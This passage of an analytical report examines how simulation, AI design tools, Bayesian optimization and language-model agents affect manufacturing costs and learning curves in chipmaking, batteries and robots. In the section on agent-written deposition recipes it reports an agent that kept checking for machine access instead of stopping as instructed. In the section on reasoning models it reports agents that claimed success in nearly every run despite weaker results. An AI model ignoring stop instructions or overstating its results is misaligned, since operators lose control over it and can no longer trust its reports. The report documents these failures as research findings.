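cost = a × (N + E)^(-b)

With b = 0.32 and E = 1,000, the first real unit costs 11% of what it otherwise would. But the company has already learned the easy lessons, so its costs hardly fall at first as output grows.

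| Doubling of real output | Fall in cost without simulation | Fall in cost after simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 100 to 200 | 20% | 3% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 20% | 12% |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 20% | 19% |

The measured learning rate therefore drops when simulation works well, and later returns to its old level. The cost advantage also fades as real experience outgrows simulated experience. By the 10,000th unit, cost is only 3% lower than it would have been without simulation. To keep a large advantage, the company would have to add useful simulated experience as fast as it adds real experience. An analyst who looked only for a higher learning rate could miss a very large benefit early in production.

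What the simulator includes limits how much useful experience it can supply. Suppose that 80% of a new product's avoidable cost comes from problems that the simulator reproduces. Even unlimited simulation would leave the other 20%, but removing the 80% would lower avoidable cost as much as about seven doublings of output at a 20% learning rate, or a 150-fold increase in production. For a product that a company makes only a few hundred times, such as a satellite, simulation could lower cost more than anything the company later learned on the factory floor.

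The article's suggestion that experience scales "at no real cost" is also too optimistic. Engineers need real wafers to calibrate a simulator and confirm its results, and the computing can be expensive. According to Guerrero, optimizing extreme ultraviolet lithography already takes billions of processor hours a year across the major fabs.

### Faster masks and chip design

Designing mask patterns is one of the most simulation-heavy steps in chipmaking. For each mask, software predicts the image on the wafer, compares its edges with the intended circuit, moves the edges of the mask pattern slightly and repeats the process. In 2024, NVIDIA announced that software it had developed with TSMC and Synopsys, a supplier of chip-design programs, made this work about 40 to 60 times faster. Most of the gain came from running the calculations in parallel on graphics processors. NVIDIA credited generative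 AI with a further doubling.

If computing a mask used to take two weeks, a speedup of 40 to 60 times would shorten that to between six and eight hours. The fab would receive its masks sooner and could use more complicated patterns, which print more accurately. But the wafers would still take months to pass through the fab, and each wafer's cost would hardly change unless the better masks raised yield.

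TSMC is also trying to speed up chip design. In November 2026 it presented its AI Design Kit, which gives AI agents access to the company's knowledge of its manufacturing process. The first version is for A14, a node that TSMC is still preparing for production. An engineer describes the task in ordinary language, and an agent from Synopsys or Cadence sets up the software that places the transistors and wires on the chip (Faisal, 2026, *TSMC Unveils an AI Design Kit That Lets AI Agents Design Chips*). Writing the scripts for this can take weeks (Faisal, 2026; Guyot, 2026, *Comment TSMC compte utiliser des agents IA pour concevoir plus vite*).

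TSMC estimates that the kit could make digital design three to five times as productive, and analog and radio design up to six times as productive. A typical chip would then take 12 months or less to develop instead of about 18. Faisal traces these numbers to a September interview with Aveek Sarkar, a director at TSMC, and stresses that they are projections. TSMC gave no measured reduction in design time when it presented the kit.

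Part of the gain would only offset harder design work. A14 has 3.6 times as many design rules (such as how close two wires may be) as the N5 family of nodes, and 4.6 times as many standard cells, the ready-made blocks that designers combine into circuits. If design work grew in proportion to either figure, a three- to fivefold rise in productivity would do little more than offset the increase.

The projected cut from 18 months to 12 is also much smaller than the productivity gain, probably because the kit covers only the physical layout. People still decide what the chip should do and how its logic works, and TSMC has not demonstrated a complete design made without people.

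### What faster design does to unit cost

Better layouts can make each chip cheaper to produce. Synopsys (2026) reports that AI assistance in its layout program improves power use, speed and area on A14, as well as designers' productivity. Area matters most for manufacturing cost. At 0.1 defects per cm², reducing the area of an 8 cm² chip by 10% fits about 11% more chips on a wafer and raises yield from 45% to 49%, which cuts the cost of a working chip by 17%. For a 1 cm² chip, the same 10% reduction cuts the cost by 11%.

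Design also has a fixed cost, which companies spread over all the chips they sell, and this can look like learning. Suppose a chip costs $300 million to design and $100 to make. After 3 million chips, the average cost including design is $200. After 6 million it is $150, a fall of 25%, even though each chip still costs $100 to make. If AI halved the cost of design, the average would be $150 after 3 million chips and $125 after 6 million, a fall of 17%. AI would have made the chips cheaper at both points but lowered the apparent learning rate.

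Faster design affects learning more directly when the chip's layout causes yield problems. If a fab discovers that an arrangement of wires often breaks, designers can change it, and AI could help them do so in days instead of weeks. The company would then fix more problems for the same number of wafers. But each change requires new masks and another run through the fab, so design time is only part of the delay. AI could also make later changes harder if its layouts are less modular.

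A shorter design cycle can also make costs appear to fall faster with output by bringing new generations to market sooner. Suppose a company's cumulative output grows by 30% a year, so that it doubles every 2.6 years, and each new chip generation cuts the cost of a given amount of computing by 30%. The cost then falls by 47% per doubling if a new generation arrives every 18 months, and by 61% if one arrives every 12 months. This difference comes entirely from more frequent generations, since the company learns no more from each wafer than before.

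The example assumes that each generation brings as large an improvement as before, which is unlikely. Much of the gain between generations comes from new process nodes, and TSMC introduces those only every two or three years. A company that redesigned its chips every year would often have to use the same node twice. It would also make fewer chips of each design and have less time to find and fix that design's yield problems.

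## Letting AI choose and run process experiments

A simulator can narrow the search for a recipe, but engineers still have to choose the final settings by testing real wafers. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, estimate that each test costs more than $1,000 for the wafer, machine time and electron microscopy. Engineers therefore usually try only about a hundred of the many trillions of possible recipes for a step. AI could reduce the total cost by choosing more informative experiments, and in some laboratories it now runs them too.

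### How Bayesian optimization works

Bayesian optimization is a common way to choose experiments when each one is expensive. The algorithm fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses it to predict the result of any untested recipe and estimate the uncertainty of that prediction. A scoring rule uses these estimates to pick the next experiment, and the algorithm updates the model with the result.

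Suppose an etching tool needs to make holes of a certain width, and engineers can change only the chamber pressure. They have tried 20 millitorr, which gave a width error of 12 nm, and 60 millitorr, which gave 6 nm. The usual model for predicting the error at other pressures is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. Here it starts from a guess of 10 nm at every pressure, give or take 5 nm, and assumes a correlation of 0.61 between results 15 millitorr apart. Close to a tested pressure, the prediction stays near the measured error and the uncertainty is small. Farther away, the prediction returns to 10 nm and the uncertainty to 5 nm.

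A simple scoring rule is

optimistic error = predicted error − uncertainty

and the algorithm picks the recipe with the lowest score. For four candidates, the scores are as follows.

| Pressure (millitorr) | Predicted error (nm) | Uncertainty (nm) | Optimistic error (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| 63 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 70 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 90 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The model predicts the lowest error at 63 millitorr, but that recipe is so close to a tested one that it can hardly be much better. The algorithm therefore picks 70. If the error at 70 is 9 nm, the model raises its predicted errors for pressures above 60, and the lowest score moves to just below 50 millitorr, on the other side of the best recipe so far.

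A real etch has about ten settings instead of one. The method stays the same, but the algorithm needs many more results before its predictions are useful.

### Lam Research's etching game

Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research created a game in which engineers competed with algorithms to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide on a simulated machine. The machine had 11 settings, including pressure, gas flows and temperature. Six measurements, such as the width of the hole and the etch rate, had to meet their targets at the same time. Each recipe cost $1,000, and each batch of one or more recipes cost another $1,000. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of success.

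Six process engineers with PhDs took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They ordered four recipes per batch on average, and 95% of the time they changed one or two settings at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000.

The researchers then ran three versions of Bayesian optimization 100 times each and stopped any run that had spent $105,000 without reaching the target. Each run began with 32 recipes spread at random over the whole range of settings. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the expert, and 11 of those came from the version that used a Gaussian process and a scoring rule like the one above. The researchers let one run of another version continue past the limit, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

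The algorithms failed because they had no prior knowledge. An engineer knows roughly how more power or a different gas will change the hole, but the algorithms had to learn everything from their own results. Testing just a high and a low value of all 11 settings in every combination would take 2,048 recipes. The algorithms also had a price disadvantage because they ordered one recipe at a time, for $2,000 each, while an engineer could order a batch of four for $1,250 per recipe.

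In a second round, the algorithms took over from the best engineer at one of five points in the search, starting with the engineer's results so far and a narrower range for each setting. The median cost fell as the handover moved later, up to the third point, and then rose. At the earliest point, each algorithm still lost to the engineer in more than half of its runs. At the third point, the Gaussian-process algorithm reached the target for a median total of $52,000, including what the engineer had spent. Gottscho (2024), in *Big data, little data, and virtual twins*, reports that 99% of that algorithm's runs from this point beat the engineer.

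The total cost is the engineer's spending plus the algorithm's. Early in the search, the engineer makes fast progress, and each result reduces the algorithm's spending by more than the result costs. Near the target, the engineer struggles to get all six measurements right at once. Further recipes from the engineer cost as much as before but no longer help the algorithm much, so they raise the total cost.

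The narrower ranges explain part of the improvement, because they raised a random recipe's chance of success 90-fold, to 0.27%. But Kanarik and colleagues estimate that random choices within those ranges would have found the target only 13% of the time, so the algorithm also contributed a great deal.

A fab could not count on the full saving. The researchers found the best handover point by trying all five, but a fab would have to guess, and handing over too early would probably raise the cost. The game also left out much of the variation between real wafers and tools, and it tracked cost but not time. Gottscho's slides give 12 to 120 hours for electron microscopy of deep holes. If each batch takes that long, the wait for 20 recipes would total 10 to 100 days when an algorithm orders them one at a time, compared with 2.5 to 25 days when an engineer orders them in batches of four.

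The V suggests one way AI could change the slope of a learning curve. In Muth's model of random search, better choices shift the curve without changing its slope, unless their advantage grows as the target gets harder. In the game, the algorithm's advantage over the engineer grew as the tolerances tightened. But this happened within the search for a single recipe, and the gain ended once that recipe met its target.

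Bayesian optimization has since worked on real wafers in dicing, the step that cuts a finished wafer into chips. Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, used it to find recipes for a three-pass laser process with 11 settings. Experts often need two to four weeks to find such a recipe for a new product. The algorithm searched mainly near its best results so far. It relied at first on quick optical measurements and only later on tests that break the chips to measure their strength.

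On production wafers, the algorithm's recipes matched the experts' recipe on strength and cut 34% faster, reducing laser time per wafer by about a quarter. Only a technician was needed to operate the machine. An expert could then make the recipe even faster, so here the human improved the algorithm's result instead of providing its starting point. The gain is a one-time reduction in the cost of one step. Dicing also gives quick feedback, while an etch's effect on yield may not show for months.

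### Language models as a source of prior knowledge

Kanarik and colleagues expected that algorithms with built-in knowledge of a process could take over from engineers earlier. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, might supply that knowledge, because their training text includes a great deal of physics and engineering.

Language models seem to give a search a better start. In *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026), a language model used a collection of domain knowledge to choose the first experiments in a search for better materials. With the same number of samples, its choices led to better results than starting points spread evenly over the range. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) compared several methods on five scientific datasets, and the only method without a language model generally lagged behind the others.

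The advantage does not always last. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) used similar methods to tune neural networks. The methods given a description of the problem started far ahead, but a standard optimizer without a language model ended up with nearly the same result as the best of them.

The early lead may not require a language model, because an optimizer can also start from settings that people already know to be reasonable. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) tested this with the same budget for every method and attributes the early gain to the default settings, not the model. A fab also has defaults, such as the recipe for a similar step on the previous node, so comparing a language model with an algorithm that starts from random recipes shows little about what the model would add.

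Other researchers give the model a larger role. *LABO* (2026) uses a language model's predictions in place of experiments and runs a real experiment only when the prediction seems too uninformative. In *VPEvolve* (2026), an agent edits the recipes that control how software corrects the patterns on lithography masks. The agent has process manuals, can inspect the layout behind an error, and keeps notes on what it learns from each trial. On both chip layers tested, its largest errors were smaller than those of seven other methods. However, the trials ran in commercial mask software, not on wafers.

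### Reasoning models and a simulated deposition tool

*Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested whether a language model could optimize a process without a separate statistical method. The process was atomic layer deposition, which builds a very thin film by exposing a wafer to two gases in turn. Each gas reacts with the surface only until it has filled all the available sites. The task was to find doses long enough to fill nearly every site without wasting gas and time.

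If the second dose is long enough, the growth in each cycle is

maximum growth × (1 − exp(−k × length of first dose))

where k is the speed of the reaction. At k = 5 per second, a dose of 0.6 seconds gives 95% of the maximum, and at k = 1 per second it takes 3 seconds.

Yanguas-Gil tested agents using two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, on five processes in a simulated tool, with two starting guesses for each process and ten runs per guess. The agent saw the results so far, wrote out its reasoning, and then either asked for more experiments or declared the process optimized. The agents usually needed 10 to 15 experiments, about as many as human experts. Half the final recipes came within 2% of maximum growth. In a separate test without a starting guess, a hint about the process cut the average number of experiments from 21 to between 13 and 16.

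The agents reported success in 199 of the 200 runs, but they were less reliable than that. When GPT-5 started from doses that were much too short on the slowest process, its final recipes averaged only 86% of maximum growth. In one set of ten runs, the agent ended three by recommending a recipe it had never tried.

The most serious failure came when Yanguas-Gil added a reaction that never stops, so that longer doses always make a thicker film. The agent detected the problem in only 14 of 30 runs. Its reasoning was mostly sound, but in the other runs it usually hadn't tested doses long enough to reveal the growth. A fab that relied on its conclusion in those runs would have adopted a process with poor control of film thickness.

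Yanguas-Gil sees no significant advantage for AI agents over machine learning or a fixed set of rules in ordinary optimization. An earlier method based on Gaussian processes needed almost ten times as many experiments as the agents, but it had to find four durations per cycle rather than two. The simulated problem, with two settings and a textbook curve, was also much easier than Lam's etch. Newer models have replaced o3 and GPT-5, so the error rates of those two models are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

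### An agent that writes recipes for a real machine

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses newer models. The deposition machine uses sputtering, which knocks atoms off a solid target so that they settle on a surface. It made an X-ray mirror with 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nm thick.

One session of Anthropic's Claude calculated growth rates from the laboratory's old records. A second session, the agent, received those rates and wrote recipes in the machine's programming language. The control software checked the recipes and limited what the agent could do. People measured the mirrors with X-rays. The researchers had decided in advance to count an average thickness within 3% of the target as a success.

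| Mirror | Basis of the recipe | Average thickness of a pair (nm) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Growth rates from the records | 8.254 | 20.5% |
| 2 | Same recipe again | 8.191 | 19.6% |
| 3 | Agent's first correction | 6.695 | 2.26% |
| 4 | Agent's second correction | 6.796 | 0.79% |

The first two mirrors failed because carbon now grew about 30% faster than the records indicated. From their measurements, the agent worked out new rates and a delay of 6.07 seconds before each layer starts to grow. Its next recipe deposited carbon for 103.55 seconds and ruthenium for 37.29 seconds. According to its formula, this would give

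0.05516 × (103.55 − 6.07) + 0.04718 × (37.29 − 6.07) = 6.85 nm

The correction is similar to run-to-run control, and a simple controller could probably have made it too. More unusually, the agent wrote working recipes and dealt with faults. A pressure fault paused the machine in five executions, and each time the agent chose to retry, which solved the problem.

The campaign still needed a lot of human help. The researchers amended the agent's instructions seven times. In the first session, both attempts failed before anything was deposited. Later, an operator forgot to load a substrate, which the agent had no way to detect, so the machine ran the whole recipe on an empty holder. The agent also kept the same deposition time for the bottom layer after measurements had shown that the layer was a third too thin. When the machine was locked, the agent kept checking for access instead of stopping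 as instructed.

Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, but the study still lists 16 defects in the software and its documentation, and attributes none of them to the agent. A larger weakness is that the researchers never made a mirror from a new recipe written by a person, as they had planned. The agent's computing cost only $42.28, but without that comparison nobody knows whether an engineer would have needed fewer mirrors.

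### How much self-driving laboratories speed up a search

A self-driving laboratory combines an algorithm that chooses experiments with robots that carry them out. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed how much such algorithms speed up the search for better materials. Their main measure is

acceleration factor = experiments the comparison method needs / experiments the algorithm needs

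for the same result. The reported factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

Most of these figures compare the algorithm with a weak alternative, such as random or evenly spaced experiments. Only two of the 33 factors in the review's table involve human choices, and both are 1.3. In one, people needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis, and the algorithm needed ten. The other compares random search with human choices, so it doesn't involve a learning algorithm. Only seven of the 33 factors come from new physical experiments, and the rest come from old data or simulations.

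In Muth's model with k = 3, learning six times as much from each experiment produces a one-time cost reduction of 45%, compared with only 8% for learning 1.3 times as much.

One study in the review had a much better human comparison, in which 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimizer each tried to raise the yield of a chemical reaction with ten adjustable conditions. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the 15th the optimizer was ahead on average. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did. Humans also led early in Lam's game, but here the optimizer caught up much sooner and without human help.

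Adesiji and colleagues also found that an algorithm's advantage over random search peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per setting and then declines, because random search eventually finds good recipes too. For Lam's 11 settings, the peak would come at 110 to 220 experiments. The expert's $105,000 would buy only 84 experiments in batches of four, so an algorithm that starts from nothing would run out of money before it reached its greatest advantage.

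### Cheaper protein after 36,000 experiments

The clearest case of experiments, rather than sales, lowering cost comes from biology. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a liquid mixture of DNA, many chemicals and lysate, which contains the working parts of broken-up cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks set out to make the process cheaper. GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

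After six rounds in six months, the test protein cost $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier result, by Olsen and colleagues in 2025. At a learning rate of 20%, this 40% reduction would take a nearly fivefold increase in cumulative production.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports testing more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues repeat those totals in their discussion, but elsewhere they count 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates for the six rounds. The figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. The robots tested each mixture four times in 20-microliter drops, so even the highest count comes to only about three liters of liquid.

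A fab can't experiment on this scale. At Lam's prices, running 36,000 recipes would cost at least $36 million. Gottscho estimates that each real recipe takes half a day, so running them all on a single machine would take 49 years.

GPT-5's share of the saving is uncertain. Before the fourth round, people switched to a different DNA design and improved the preparation of the lysate. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper by Olsen and colleagues. Results then improved sharply, but these changes came at once, so their effects can't be separated.

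The paper's figures also allow a rough breakdown of the cost.

| | Olsen and colleagues | Cheapest new mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Lysate and DNA per liter | $1,532 | $1,204 |
| Other ingredients per liter | $144 | $79 |
| Total per liter | $1,676 | $1,283 |
| Protein per liter | 2.4 g | 3.04 g |
| Cost per gram | $698 | $422 |

More than four fifths of the saving per liter came from using less lysate and DNA. Unless otherwise noted, every reaction contained the same amounts of both, so GPT-5 apparently did not choose those amounts. If the two ingredients had still cost $1,532 per liter, the cost per gram would have fallen by 24% instead of 40%. But using less of them lowers the cost per gram only if the mixture still makes enough protein, and GPT-5's mixture made more.

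The comparison has other weaknesses. The $698 comes from Olsen and colleagues' published results, not from a test in the same laboratory. Smith and colleagues did not test how well a Bayesian optimizer or a team of biologists would do with the same number of experiments. The result also may not carry over to other products. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on 12 other proteins, it produced only six in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory method.

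Even so, the cost fell considerably before anyone sold protein made this way. The experiments are a fixed cost, like chip design. If they cost $1 million, for example, the saving of $276 per gram would pay for them after about 3,600 grams.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test for chipmaking would compare experienced engineers alone, engineers who hand over to an algorithm, and a language-model agent on the same real machines, with the same number of wafers and days. It should also include Bayesian optimization starting from the best existing recipe, to show whether the agent adds anything to a good default. The budget should count engineers' hours, computing and failed runs.

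The researchers would have to set the targets and the timing of any handover in advance. They would also need to alternate the methods on each machine, so that drift does not favor one method, and test the final recipes on fresh wafers and other machines. A recipe that won because of a lucky measurement would probably fail that test.

One search per method is not enough, because the results of both people and algorithms vary from run to run. If a method were tested on ten different process steps and beat the engineers on nine, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since two equally good methods would split nine to one or wider only about 2% of the time. Testing four methods on ten steps would cost up to $4.2 million if each search cost up to $105,000, as in Lam's game.

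The test would have to continue with harder targets to detect a change in the learning curve's slope. The curve would be steeper only if the algorithm's advantage kept growing, for example if it needed half as many wafers as the engineers to reach the first target, a quarter as many for the second and an eighth as many for the third.

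## Applying machine learning to batteries, cars and robots

Process experiments in a fab are expensive and slow to produce results. Battery, car and robot factories usually have fewer sensors at each step and do more assembly, but some of their trials are much cheaper.

### Predicting a battery's life from its first cycles

A lithium-ion battery loses a little capacity with each cycle of charge and discharge. Its cycle life is the number of cycles before capacity drops to a set level, often 80% of the original. Engineers have to wear the battery out to measure its cycle life directly, which can take months or years.

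Predicting a battery's life from its early cycles avoids most of the wait for it to fail. After 100 cycles, two batteries may each have lost almost no capacity, but the way the voltage falls during discharge may already have changed more in one than in the other. A model trained on batteries that engineers ran to failure can learn which early changes precede a short life.

Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, combined such a model with Bayesian optimization to find which of 224 schedules for charging a battery to 80% in ten minutes caused the least wear. Their laboratory could test 48 batteries at once, and a battery took about 40 days to fail, so testing every schedule three times would have taken 14 rounds, or 560 days. The model instead predicted each battery's life from its first 100 cycles,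 which took four days, and the algorithm used the predictions to choose the next 48 tests. The search took four rounds, or 16 days.

Each round was ten times shorter and there were 3.5 times fewer rounds, which cut testing time 35-fold. But that figure assumes a baseline of testing every schedule three times, which few engineers would do. In a smaller comparison, the method needed 500 battery-hours to match what choosing schedules at random, without early prediction, achieved in about 7,700, a 15-fold saving. Most of that saving came from shorter tests rather than better choices.

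The researchers then ran 45 batteries to failure on nine of the schedules. The model had overestimated how long they would last, probably because these batteries had spent longer in storage than the ones it was trained on, but it ranked the schedules well. Its top three averaged 895 cycles, compared with 728 for four schedules based on earlier research. If a battery lasts 23% longer and costs the same to make, it costs 19% less per cycle, a gain that a learning curve for cost per battery would not show.

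The model's training data came from 41 batteries that had already failed, and a company with a new design has no such batteries. In *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem by training only on public records of small cylindrical cells. They then predicted the lives of much larger flat cells from Farasis Energy, a battery maker that funded the study and helped write it. Their method uses each cell's early cycles to estimate the parameters of a physics model, such as how fast lithium moves through the electrodes. These parameters mean the same thing in small and large cells, so what the method learns from one kind can apply to the other.

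The 123 Farasis cells came in eight types, and the researchers sorted them into 37 groups by type and test conditions. They predicted the average life of all 37 groups with a mean error of 7.2%, using only the first 50 cycles from 26 of them. They estimate this would cut the evaluation from 1,333 days to 33.

University of Michigan Engineering's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days' data* (2026) says the method predicts how long unbuilt prototypes will last. But for the 11 groups without early data, the method's last step used only the test conditions, such as temperature and current, so it is probably better at predicting how a known cell will behave in new conditions than how a new material will behave. The typical error for these groups was also larger, at 142 cycles compared with 56 for the others.

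Farasis had already run these cells long enough to measure their actual lifetimes. A company that stopped every test after 50 cycles could not tell when its predictions were wrong, so it would still have to wear out some batteries. Shorter tests let engineers try more designs in the same time but, like faster experiments in a fab, they shift the learning curve only once unless they keep getting shorter.

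### Quality control in battery factories

Ni Jun, the manufacturing chief of the Chinese battery maker CATL, said in June 2026 that car batteries need a defect rate of about one in a billion, because a car can contain thousands of cells (TMTPost's *倪军：电池良率需达十亿分之一，将成为汽车软件平台的“能源底座”* (2026)). If a car has 5,000 cells and three in a million are faulty, 1.5% of cars will contain a faulty cell. If one in a billion is faulty, five cars in a million will contain one.

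A new plant partly owned by CATL has 6,800 quality control points and aims to make one cell per second with defects in the parts-per-billion range, according to Gasgoo's *CATL-BAIC battery plant rolls out its first cell* (2026). At that speed, a plant with a defect rate of one in a billion would make one faulty cell every 32 years, which is too few to confirm the rate or train a model on.

Ordinary rejects are far more common. A plant run by the Chinese company EVE Energy makes 300 cells a minute with a yield of 97%, according to *EVE Energy's Battery Plant Joins Global Lighthouse Network*. If it runs around the clock, it rejects about 13,000 cells a day. Those rejects give a model plenty of data, but eliminating all of them would cut the cost of a good cell by only 3%.

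Faster production could save more than higher yields. CATL (2022) quoted the World Economic Forum as saying that CATL's Yibin plant sped up its line by 17% and cut yield loss by 14% after adding AI and other automation. If the starting yield was 97%, the smaller loss would lower the cost of a good cell by about 0.4%. If the faster line used the same equipment, the equipment cost per cell would fall by 15%. The Forum did not separate AI's effect from that of the other automation.

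Engineers need quick measurements to catch rare faults early. *Lie Generator Networks Extract EIS-Grade Battery Diagnostics from Pulse Relaxation Data* (2026) tested one such measurement on 254 Samsung cells from 32 production batches. A model analyzed how each cell's voltage responded to a single 40-second test. In abnormal batches, the faster part of the response sped up by about a fifth while the slower part hardly changed, which points to a problem at the electrode surfaces. Resistance was also 66% higher in those batches, so a simple resistance check might have found them too, though without locating the problem.

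CATL says that AI inspection now finds every defect in one type of weld, which makes a helium leak test unnecessary (All About Industries). Dropping the test saves money immediately, but it also removes an independent check on the inspection model, which, like virtual metrology, needs occasional real measurements.

Some faults will still appear only after sale. CATL's head, Robin Zeng, blames rushed car development and price competition for battery quality problems in China, according to Lenta.ru's *Крупнейший производитель батарей для электрокаров назвал причины снижения их качества* (2026). Huang (2026) reports in *When 72% of the world's EV batteries are Chinese, one defect travels* that, in the same month, a quality controversy involving the carmaker GAC Aion put its supplier CALB, the world's fourth-largest maker of car batteries, under scrutiny. A plant that makes one cell per second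 produces over 31 million a year, so a fault that takes a year to appear could affect millions of cells.

### Productivity losses in American factories

The best evidence on AI across manufacturing comes from US Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of businesses. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured AI use with an index covering technologies such as machine vision and tasks such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting. About 23% of plants used any AI in 2021.

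They estimated the effect of AI use on productivity in three ways. The figures below are for a plant or firm whose AI use is one standard deviation higher. For plants, productivity means output relative to all inputs, including labor and machinery.

| Comparison | Sample | Difference in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Plants with more and less AI, adjusted for other differences | About 28,500 plants in 2021 | −1.3% |
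| Plants whose AI use depended on having AI expertise | The same plants | −44% |
| The same firms before and after adoption | About 55,000 firms, 2012 and 2017 | −2% |

The −44% applies only to marginal adopters, about 3% of the sample. It comes from an instrumental-variables comparison between plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier and plants whose managers did not. The second group used slightly more AI, by 0.08 standard deviations, and had about 6% lower output per worker. The estimate rests on the assumption that AI caused the whole gap, which is multiplied by about 12 to get the effect of a full standard deviation. If the groups differed in some other way that affected productivity by 1%, the estimate would be off by about 12%.

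McElheran and colleagues checked for this in job shops, which make small custom orders. Expertise made no clear difference to AI use in these shops, so it should have had no link with productivity either, and they found no link. But the margin of error was about 6% either way, as large as the gap. The evidence for a small average loss is therefore much better than the evidence for a very large one.

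Among the marginal adopters, AI also led plants to hold more half-finished goods, use more robots and employ fewer people, which suggests that the loss came from disruption. The losses were concentrated in older firms. Estimates from the before-and-after comparison imply that AI raised productivity in firms younger than about 13 years and lowered it in older ones.

This may be partly because AI displaced existing ways of learning. Plants more than 25 years old dropped some management routines, especially reviews of performance data by ordinary workers, and McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of those plants' productivity loss to this. They also describe an earlier study of an American car factory, where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to improve the work of everyone in a similar position. If AI replaced such a system without collecting the same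 knowledge, it could lower the factory's learning rate as well as temporarily raise its costs.

The gains that followed were small. For each additional standard deviation of AI use in 2017, sales per worker grew by an extra 0.3% over the next four years, and employment by an extra 0.8%. That growth in sales per worker would offset only about a sixth of a 2% loss. The figures also leave out firms that closed, and McElheran and colleagues say they probably overstate AI's benefit. The pattern of losses before gains fits what economists call a J-curve, but the data do not show when, or whether, the average firm came out ahead. The data also mostly predate generative AI, so newer systems may have different effects.

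### How a dip distorts a learning curve

Suppose a factory has a learning rate of 20% and adopts an AI system that disrupts production but brings no lasting benefit. After one doubling of cumulative output, the disruption makes each unit 20% more expensive than it would otherwise be. After two doublings the extra cost is 10%, and after three it is zero.

| Doublings of cumulative production | Cost without AI | Cost with AI | Fall over the last doubling with AI |
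|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | |
| 1 | 80 | 96 | 4% |
| 2 | 64 | 70 | 27% |
| 3 | 51 | 51 | 27% |

A curve fitted to all four rows gives a learning rate of 21%. An analyst who started with the first figures after adoption would get 27% and might credit AI with the increase, while one who had only the first two rows would get 4% and might conclude that AI had nearly stopped the factory from learning. A fair test therefore needs data from before adoption until well after the recovery.

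A dip of 2% would be hard to see, since it cancels only about a tenth of the progress from one doubling. A 44% loss of productivity would raise unit cost by 79% if wages and other input prices stayed the same, which would undo more than two and a half doublings. Closures can also distort the curve, because if the factories with the worst dips shut down, the industry's average cost falls even though the others haven't improved.

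### Which robot costs AI could reach

Robots range from handmade prototypes to mass-market goods. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Humanoid output has doubled about every six months, but it started from a tiny base, and the robots are mainly for research and marketing.

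The main bottleneck for humanoids is precision reducers, gear units that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40. The world makes about 3 million a year of the type used in joints such as the thighs, and the study's basic humanoid design needs six of these. Even if all of them went into humanoids, they would be enough for only 500,000 robots a year. The supply of a second type, common in elbows, sets the same limit. Robots with highly dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers.

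Reducers look like a good target for AI process control. Their tolerances are in micrometers, not the nanometers of chipmaking, and they can be made without a clean room. A gear maker can measure a tooth soon after cutting it and adjust the machine as the tool wears, much as a fab adjusts deposition time. If AI increased the output of good reducers of both scarce types by 10%, manufacturers could make up to 50,000 more humanoids a year. Reducer prices might not fall at first, because suppliers can keep them high while reducers are scarce.

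AI control could also reduce the cost of winding motors, assembling joints and calibrating finished robots. It can reduce how much steel, copper and magnet material is wasted, but not the price per kilogram of these materials. A robot maker also buys cameras, chips and battery cells from much larger industries. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the world's cameras, so making more robots would hardly affect camera prices.

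Suppose AI affects 30% of a robot's cost and raises the learning rate for that part from 20% to 30%, while the other 70% keeps falling by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. The robot's total cost then falls by 23% in the first doubling. After five doublings, the part that AI improves has shrunk to 18% of the total, and the next doubling cuts the total by 22%. If the other 70% were mostly materials with steady prices, the robot's learning rate would be far lower.

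Humanoid robots could also get much cheaper without AI. If cumulative production grew 30-fold, an ordinary learning rate of 20% would cut their cost by two thirds. A steep fall in cost over a few years would therefore be poor evidence that AI had raised the learning rate.

### Data, trials and delays compared

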